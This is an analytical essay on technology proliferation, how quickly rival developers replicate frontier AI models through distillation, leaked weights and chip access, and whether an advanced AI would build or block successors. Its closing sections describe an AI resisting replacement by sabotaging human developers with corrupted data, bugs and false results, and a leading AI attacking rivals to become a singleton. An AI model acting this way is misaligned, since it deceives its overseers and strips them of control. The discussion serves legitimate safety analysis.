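If ten actors each have a 5% chance of success per year, the chance that all ten fail in a given year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. Over five years, the chance that they all fail every year is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The chance of at least one success therefore rises to about 92%, even though each actor is unlikely to succeed in any particular year.

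The arithmetic is right, and it explains why a norm that nearly everyone respects may still fail, as it did with He Jiankui. But the assumption of independence is weak.

Even with many actors, success may be far from certain if they all depend on the same materials. Suppose ten actors need something that only one group of suppliers can provide, and there is an even chance that these suppliers refuse everyone for five years. If the suppliers do sell, each actor has a 10% chance of success per year. Each actor's chance in the first year is then 5% on average, but the chance that anyone succeeds within five years is only about 50%. Adding more actors would hardly raise it, because in half of the cases they would all be refused.

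A treaty can reduce the number of actors or each one's chance of success. If seven of the ten sign and comply, there is still a 54% chance that at least one of the other three succeeds within five years. If inspections and export controls also cut each remaining actor's chance to 1% per year, the figure falls to 14%. This is close to what happened with nuclear weapons. Most countries promised not to build them, and the rest found them harder to build.

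One actor's success can make others more likely to follow. China's nuclear test in 1964 strengthened the case for a bomb in India, and India's in 1974 did the same in Pakistan. If one success raises the yearly chance for each of nine other actors from 5% to 15%, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in the following year rises from 37% to 77%. Restraint can also spread. According to Lavoy, Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the hope that Israel would follow, although Israel never did. When actors copy one another, the likely outcome is that either almost none of them go ahead or many do.

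The formula can also be used to estimate the yearly chance of success from what has happened. If ten groups had each had an independent 5% chance per year of cloning a person since Dolly, the chance of 29 years without a success would be about one in three million. Even if the combined chance for all groups had been only 10% per year, the chance of no success in that time would be about 5%. The real yearly chance was therefore probably lower, unless someone has succeeded in secret. Hundreds of laboratories can clone mammals, but almost none were trying to clone a person, so they do not count as groups in this calculation.

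### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks that people concerned about AI give up on restraint too easily. According to Matuschak's notes on *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she argues that they have come to treat a slowdown as unthinkable without giving it much thought. The notes also mention a double standard: the same people who consider it reasonable to try to build something godlike are unambitious about slowing the work down.

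AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of ethical concerns or harm that would fall mainly on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated. The group thinks geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could be worth trillions of dollars a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back even the experiments. Some countries rejected nuclear power after local protests grew into national movements. Ethics committees have mostly avoided vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and the group estimates that the resulting delay with Covid-19 vaccines caused between 100,000 and a million deaths.

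These cases show that a technology may not go ahead even when its benefits are large. They also show that restraint can be a mistake, since the group counts the lives lost to it. They are limited as precedents for AI because their benefits were spread over many people. A country that cools the planet pays for it and shares the gain with everyone else, so it has less reason to act alone than an AI company, which can sell what it builds. Nuclear power is a closer precedent, because a country that rejects it gives up electricity of its own. Some countries did reject it while others went on building. That was real restraint, but the same pattern wouldn't help much with a technology that is dangerous to everyone wherever it is built.

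In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. They met in California the next year and agreed on safety rules, and most of the work resumed. The halt gave researchers time to make the technology safer, and it was easier to accept because it was meant to be temporary.

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita draws the opposite lesson from the bomb in *Why would anyone build it?* (2026). He asks why people at AI companies are working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, when many of them think it might destroy civilisation, and he looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Some physicists thought that what can be discovered will be discovered, so there was little point in asking whether to go ahead. Frisch and Peierls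 wrote in 1940 that a bomb might be unsuitable for Britain because it would kill so many civilians, but that Germany might be building one and the best reply would be a similar weapon. Governments came to see the bomb as a mark of national power. And people who understood the danger in theory could not quite believe in it. Tallarita admits that he is the same, having worried about superintelligence since 2015 without changing how he lives.

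He says AI developers now give the same reasons, and concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, it is "extremely likely" that someone will build it. He acknowledges that some things are different this time.

Tallarita explains well why capable people build something they fear, but his conclusion rests on a single technology, which he chose because people did build it. A study of cloning would have turned up researchers who could have gone ahead and didn't. Frisch and Peierls were wrong about the German threat. The German project probably employed about 1,000 people in total, by an estimate that Holloway cites, and never came close to producing a bomb. Fear of Germany was enough to get the first bomb built, even though Germany was hardly trying to build one. But even with the bomb, most of the many countries that later could have built one did not.

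That doesn't make Tallarita's prediction wrong. The United States built the bomb during a world war, when almost nobody outside the project knew enough to object. One determined government was enough, and superintelligence would also need only one builder. The countries that abstained are more relevant to what would happen afterwards, and they abstained under pressure from powerful states that already had the bomb.

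More than a billion people already use AI, whereas few countries were eager for a bomb and hardly anyone is eager for a clone. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) says the comparison with nuclear weapons has become ubiquitous in debates about AI policy, and she adds a reason to distrust it. An American president can order a nuclear strike, but nobody releases warheads for the public to use and improve, as companies do with AI models. The Soviet Union obtained the plans of the Nagasaki bomb and still needed years and hundreds of thousands of workers to build its own, while someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it.

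## How quickly rival developers match an AI system

A company that has trained a model can run more copies of it straight away. Rivals usually don't have the weights, so they have to train their own system, but they can often do it faster and more cheaply than the first developer did. They can study the first model's answers, read the developer's papers and hire its staff. In recent cases the delay has ranged from a few weeks to about ten months, depending on the rival and the skill.

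### What a copy costs

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies belonged to an imagined future system, but the same arithmetic works for a model of today's size. A model's weights are also called its parameters, and many large models use only some of them, the active parameters, for each token. The model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each active parameter. A model with 10¹¹ of them therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose that training it took 10²⁶ operations, which is a large run. The same number of operations, spent on running the model, would produce:

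10²⁶ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens

A copy that writes ten tokens a second, faster than most people read, produces about 3.2 × 10⁸ tokens in a year. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run about 1.6 million copies for a year. If training took three months, the same machines could in principle run four times as many copies at once.

The real number of copies would be lower. Chips must hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory, including the inactive ones, and they often sit idle waiting for data from that memory. Each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on. Attention, the step that relates each new token to the earlier ones, takes more operations as the text gets longer. Chips therefore tend to run further below their top speed when generating text than when training a model. If they reached 40% of top speed in training and 10% in generating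 text, the estimate would fall from 1.6 million copies to about 400,000.

An outsider with the weights can start on a much smaller scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fit on a single large hard drive. Running the model takes more equipment, but sixteen of Nvidia's B300 chips have enough memory. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) put the rental price of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, so sixteen would cost about $115 an hour. They could handle many conversations at once.

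Using somebody else's computers can be cheaper still. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### Published and leaked weights

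Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them privately and train them further. AISI points out that a company can monitor or withdraw a model on its own servers and ban users who misuse it, but permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Users can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When it occasionally refused a hacking task, they asked again.

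Weights can also leak by accident or be stolen. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Companies guard their best models more closely. A thief who stole one would have a copy to train further, but would not learn how the developer made it.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It sends the stronger model, the teacher, a great many questions and saves the answers. Then it trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers, with the usual −log p penalty. A developer that can see the probability *q* the teacher gives to every possible next token can use a richer penalty:

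L = −Σ q(x) log p(x)

Here *p* is the student's probability for token *x*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The student then also learns which other tokens the teacher rated as nearly as likely. Companies seldom reveal their models' full probabilities, so a rival usually has to train on the text alone.

Even the text is useful, especially if it includes the teacher's reasoning. A model that learns from rewards has to find a correct solution by trial and error before it receives any, whereas a student is trained on the whole solution from the start. In 2025, DeepSeek compared the two methods on an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on a 2024 mathematics competition after training with rewards, and 72.6% after training on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model.

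A student model may need very few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another open-weight model of that size on 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on the same competition, 56.7% to 44.6%. But only this last step was cheap. Alibaba had already spent far more on training the model they started from.

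Companies also appear to distil rivals' models on a large scale without permission. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. These are accusations from competitors. If Anthropic is right and an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, Moonshot collected about 46 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in ordinary training.

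The quality of the examples matters more than their number, so companies now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning and block accounts that seem to be collecting answers. Rivals can't distil a model that a company keeps entirely to itself, but the company can't stop them from building a comparable one on their own.

### Papers, staff and parallel work

Rivals learn much from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. DeepSeek published its method for R1 in January 2025, and within about a week the AI company Hugging Face started a public project to reproduce it. The leading American companies have since become more secretive about how they train their models.

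Papers also tend to leave out what failed, but employees remember it and can take that knowledge to a rival. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in April 2023 and released its first model that September. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, reportedly for very large sums. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so it is unclear how much the new staff contributed.

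Developers often don't need to copy a rival's system to match it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on the same index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Merton's account of multiple discovery would predict such close scores, since researchers at the three companies have read the same papers, use similar chips and work on the same problem.

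### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known model that reasoned at length before it answered. OpenAI kept the method and the full reasoning secret. DeepSeek released R1 and its weights on 20 January 2025, four months after the preview and about six weeks after the full version of o1. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a January 2025 analysis that found R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

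DeepSeek had a strong general model to start from, and OpenAI had already revealed the most useful fact, that rewarding a model for correct answers after long reasoning works. Soviet physicists similarly learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied having trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden from users.

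R1 is close to the best case for a follower. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release. A model can also score well on tests without being useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from.

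### How far open-weight models trail

To measure a delay, researchers look for the date when closed models first reached the score that an open-weight model has just achieved. Few benchmarks last long enough for this, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical method that joins many benchmarks into one scale. Roughly, it treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as:

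score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Epoch's index uses this method, which can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, given enough overlapping results.

| Source | Skill | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
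| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

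The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that some open-weight models' public scores are inflated, either because the test questions were in their training data or because developers optimized for the tests. The private results are probably a better guide to performance on new problems. All of these delays are measured from a closed model's release. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so rivals are further behind the leading laboratory than these delays suggest.

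How close Kimi K3.1 Pro came to the leading models depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By that measure, Moonshot had almost caught up. On AISI's simulated cyberattacks, however, the model performed like the best closed models of June.

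### A model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This did not keep the capability rare for long, as OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and on Epoch's cybersecurity index Mythos Preview scored 165 and GPT-5.5 scored 162. The releases were so close together that OpenAI must have been far along in developing GPT-5.5 when Mythos Preview came out.

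Open-weight models took longer. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 had reached 160 by October, but warn that some scores on this index rest on only a few tests. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and wrote working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

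Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Kimi model did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model got through the hardest network. About seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, then, anyone with enough chips could run a model that matched a later member of the same family on these attacks. The restriction gave defenders those months to repair their software, though GPT-5.5 shortened the period when only chosen organisations had such a tool.

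### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Followers also benefit from better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If the price of an operation stays the same, a training run that costs *K* today will cost this much after *t* years:

K / 6ᵗ

A $1 billion run would cost $1 billion / 216, or about $4.6 million, three years later. That would take it from the budget of a few giant companies to that of a modest start-up. An older projection from the think tank CNAS had the cost falling more slowly, by about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, even with better hardware included. At that rate, the same run would cost about $16 million after three years.

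Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5. The model came out in August 2025 and scored 150 on Epoch's general index. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations, about an eleventh as many. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, notes that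 the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover better algorithms.

There are several reasons to doubt that a newcomer could repeat a $1 billion training run for $4.6 million. That figure covers only the final run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. A newcomer would also need to know the better methods, many of which companies keep secret. If it used distillation, training its model on the outputs of an existing one, its training bill would omit the cost of the existing model. Epoch AI similarly argues that regulation often fails to count the computing used for distillation and artificial training data.

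Efficiency gains may also depend on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large models far more than small ones. A developer with a small budget would then gain less than the average gain. The sixfold yearly gain is also an estimate of past progress, and it may not continue for the next three years.

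These objections affect how far the cost of replication falls more than whether it falls. They also concern the cost of matching a fixed level of capability. Leading companies use the better methods too, so a follower can reach last year's frontier cheaply and still be a year behind. For a dangerous skill such as hacking, last year's level may be enough for an attacker.

### Chips and the American rule of November 2026

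Developers with better algorithms still need chips, which are scarce and unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* noted that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Companies that want to train a rival model have to compete for chips with everyone who wants to use an existing one.

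The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop this, according to BIS (2026), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

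"Significant" means more than 12 million units on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need about ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. In about seven months, they could do as many operations as Epoch estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5. The limit therefore rules out a frontier-sized run but allows smaller ones, and better algorithms will make the models trained in those smaller runs more capable each year.

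The same rule scrapped an earlier control on exporting some model weights, which the government had already decided not to enforce. American policy now restricts the chips but not the weights, although anyone can send weights over the internet, unlike chips or enriched uranium.

### Delay or prevention

Reuters reported in late November that the restrictions were working to some extent. Its anonymous sources, quoted in The Business Times, said Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

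A longer interval between releases would put Moonshot further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If a model trails by *L* months at release and the next one follows *T* months later, the gap grows from *L* to about *L* + *T* and averages *L* + *T*/2. If *L* is five months, increasing *T* from six months to twelve would raise the average gap from eight months to eleven. With fewer chips, *L* would probably grow too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may slip up to nine months behind.

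Moonshot and Z.ai are already looking for ways around the restrictions. Constantin reports that Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta, is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. It also released a stopgap model, GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like models three or four times its size. These substitutes are all worse than unrestricted access to American chips and models, since the companies would otherwise have used them first.

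So the evidence suggests a delay of months, perhaps more than a year if enforcement is strict and Chinese chips improve slowly. To prevent rivals from catching up at all, the restrictions would have to tighten as fast as training gets cheaper, and AI systems that do AI research could make it cheaper still. The restrictions can't delay access to models whose weights are already public. They also don't slow the fastest rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview without smuggled chips or stolen answers, and Google, Meta and OpenAI can keep buying as many chips as Nvidia and its competitors will sell them.

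## Whether the first system would build others or block them

People at AI companies still decide which systems to build next. A sufficiently capable system could influence what gets built by designing its own successor, refusing to design one, or sabotaging the work of rival developers.

### Good's argument and its premises

The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would lead to better ones. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

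Good's reasoning shows what the machine *could* do, not that it would do it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, built this gap into a more careful version. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline:

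1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI existed by 2040.

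For the first premise, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on whether improving the method produces greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but refining it does not produce geniuses. Machine learning is different, because developers can nearly always improve the learning program or train it for longer, as they have done with every generation of language models so far.

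The third premise is Good's argument, and it assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. But if the gains shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks large gains are more plausible, because small differences between people can have huge effects on what they design. Turing helped to invent the computer, and an average person would have invented nothing comparable. This example is weak because inventing the computer did not make Turing any better at inventing.

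The time per generation also matters. If a training run takes three months, 49 generations take about 12 years, which gives people plenty of time to intervene. If a run takes a week, they take less than a year. In 1996 Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which the designers run on the computers they are improving. If computer speed doubles with every two years of *their* work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, and the time needed to manufacture chips would slow the process long before it reached physical limits. Yudkowsky later dropped the argument.

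Chalmers also asks whether people care about the ability that improves. A system might become far better at programming without becoming much better at curing diseases or winning wars. But he considers defeaters the most serious obstacle, particularly a lack of motivation. People might decide against building AI+. AI+ might also decide against building anything more capable, either because its designers made it that way or because it sees that a successor would not be in its interests, and it might stop everyone else from building one.

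One reply is that a single AI+ strongly motivated to build better systems would be enough. Chalmers allows that this may be right if that system comes first. If it comes later, existing AI+ systems may be able to block it.

### How much AI research AI already does

An intelligence explosion could begin before any machine beats people at everything, because AI systems can already do parts of AI research. In one test, CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

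In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. The figure measures only who led the work, so if Claude led many routine tasks while people made the few decisions that mattered most, it would have contributed much less than 26% of the progress. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check measurements like this one from inside the company.

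METR, which times AI systems on software tasks, has studied the related question of how much faster Anthropic is making progress. Globaia, a website that summarises the findings, says METR used internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

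Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from other developers. METR also warned that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Making researchers more productive speeds up progress by less than one might expect, because they also wait for experiments to run. Suppose that work which AI can speed up takes a fraction *f* of the total time, and AI makes that work *s* times as fast. The whole process then speeds up by:

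1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If *f* is one half, making the researchers four times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.6, and even infinitely fast researchers would only double it. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood thinks a fivefold gain would be enough. In this simple formula, Anthropic's estimate implies that *f* is about 51%, and Redwood's implies about 63%. A small disagreement about how much time researchers spend waiting therefore changes the required productivity gain by a factor of eight. The formula leaves out the possibility that better researchers would choose better experiments.

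The boldest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario "AI 2027". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's estimate to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In November they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. That is roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which would let it automate all white-collar work.

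These dates come from extending trends in several ways. A straight line through recent progress gives the second half of 2027. An exponential curve through staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full computer model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but several use data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

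The group's earlier forecasts were too cautious, at least about the present. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. These surprises are a reason to expect fast progress but also to distrust the model, and the group says it has not worked out why the model was wrong.

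AI systems such as Claude are already helping to build their successors, but the developers decide to build those successors and tell the systems to help.

### Why a system might refuse to build a successor

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI able to improve itself probably would, because it could get more of whatever it wants by being smarter.

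Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this overlooks a danger to the AI. He starts from the usual reasons for worrying about advanced AI: a very capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and nobody knows how to make sure it ends up with the goals its makers intended. An AI that set out to build a better AI would face the same problems. When he writes that an AI would "fear" its successor, he means only that it would act as though it did.

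Salib's example is a system that developers reward for making paper clips. It makes them by bending metal, and it comes to value the bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. The successor is an improvement for the developers but a disaster for the first system, which now has a stronger rival that wants all the metal.

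Training has produced mismatches like this. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. The program learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. When the researchers later put twice as many keys as chests in the world, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were useless.

A system could train its successor on the same reward, but the successor might still learn different goals. A system's learned goals are spread across billions of weights that neither people nor the system can fully interpret. Salib concludes that controlling a successor's goals would be about as hard for an AI as controlling an AI's goals is for people.

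Whether a system would hold back then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, building a more capable system, and giving that system the goals it wants. Salib thinks they will probably arrive in that order, since most people can grasp the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the goals they want. He predicts that progress would level off once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems had any say, because they would wait until they could build successors safely. That would give people time to solve the same problem first.

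He also considers the case where the problem of goals is easier than improving AI. A system could then improve itself without delay. But people can already improve AI, so they would probably have solved the easier problem too. This assumes that the problem is as hard for the system as it is for people. A system that learned to read its own weights might be able to pass on its own goals long before people knew how to give it theirs.

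Progress has not levelled off. In 2024 Salib found that GPT-4 could explain the danger a successor would pose to an AI. Models have since become much better at AI research, yet they work on their successors when asked. This does not necessarily refute his argument, which concerns systems that pursue their own goals, not tools that people use to improve AI. Today's models may have no lasting goals for a successor to threaten, or may not act on the goals they have. But "if the AIs have any say" is a lot to assume, because a company whose model refused to help could train it until it agreed, or use another model.

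Salib's argument is more convincing about successors than about copies. A system that worried about its successors could still run more copies of itself, rent faster chips, or write better tools without changing its own weights. Salib replies that copies might become rivals if each wants to be the one that bends the metal, and that big groups often do things none of their members want. He adds that a much faster version of a system might develop new goals, and that making better hardware could require a chip factory, which people would notice. But renting chips is easier to hide, and agents in AISI's July test left each other offers of help, which suggests that copies working on the same task may cooperate.

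It also implies that if a system did not want a more capable rival, it would have as much reason to stop human developers from building one as to avoid building one itself. Its reason to stop them might even be stronger, since they would probably switch off the old system once they had a better one. Salib suggests that it could corrupt their data, add bugs to their code or feed them false results. People would then be safe from superintelligence only because an AI was deceiving them. A few systems might coordinate to block development more easily than governments or companies could agree to hold back, because there would be fewer of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code.

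### What it would take to stop every rival

A system that could stop all its rivals for good would be what Bostrom calls a singleton. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that the first system might manage this if it improved quickly enough. If it went from human level to far beyond it in only days, no other project would be likely to catch up in that time. He thought it would need very strong abilities, such as hacking, strategic planning, persuading people and inventing new technology.

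Whoever has a lead may not use it to block rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. Bostrom says a group of people who could take over the world might hold back because they disagree, dislike risk, or already have most of what they want. He thinks some AI systems would have none of these reasons.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduced the contest to three lengths of time. *A* is the time the leader needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival, *D* is the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and *L* is how far the rival lags behind. The leader wins if:

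A < L + D

If the rival lags the first system by 60 days and needs three days to prepare a defence, an attack that takes six days succeeds easily. If the lag is 15 days, the rival is ready on day 18, so an attack that takes 30 days comes too late. The time the systems take to become this capable does not matter, as long as it is the same for both.

The leader always has an advantage in this model because any lag gives it extra time. But an attacker has to beat every rival, and each additional one adds another condition for success and uses some of the attacker's resources. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also note that a system may not know whether it is the leader. If another system might be about to attack, defense becomes more attractive. The model assumes that such an attack is possible, which nobody has shown.

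How much a lead is worth depends on how fast the systems improve. If capability doubles every *d* days, a leader that is *L* days ahead is stronger by a factor of:

2^(L/d)

Anthropic and OpenAI released models of similar hacking ability in the same month, so suppose the lead is 30 days. The leader would be only about 6% stronger than its rival if capability doubles once a year, but nearly 20 times as strong if it doubles every week. Training runs currently take months, so a one-month lead is less than one model generation. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which is still far from capability doubling every week, but a system that could improve without a new training run might get much closer to that rate.

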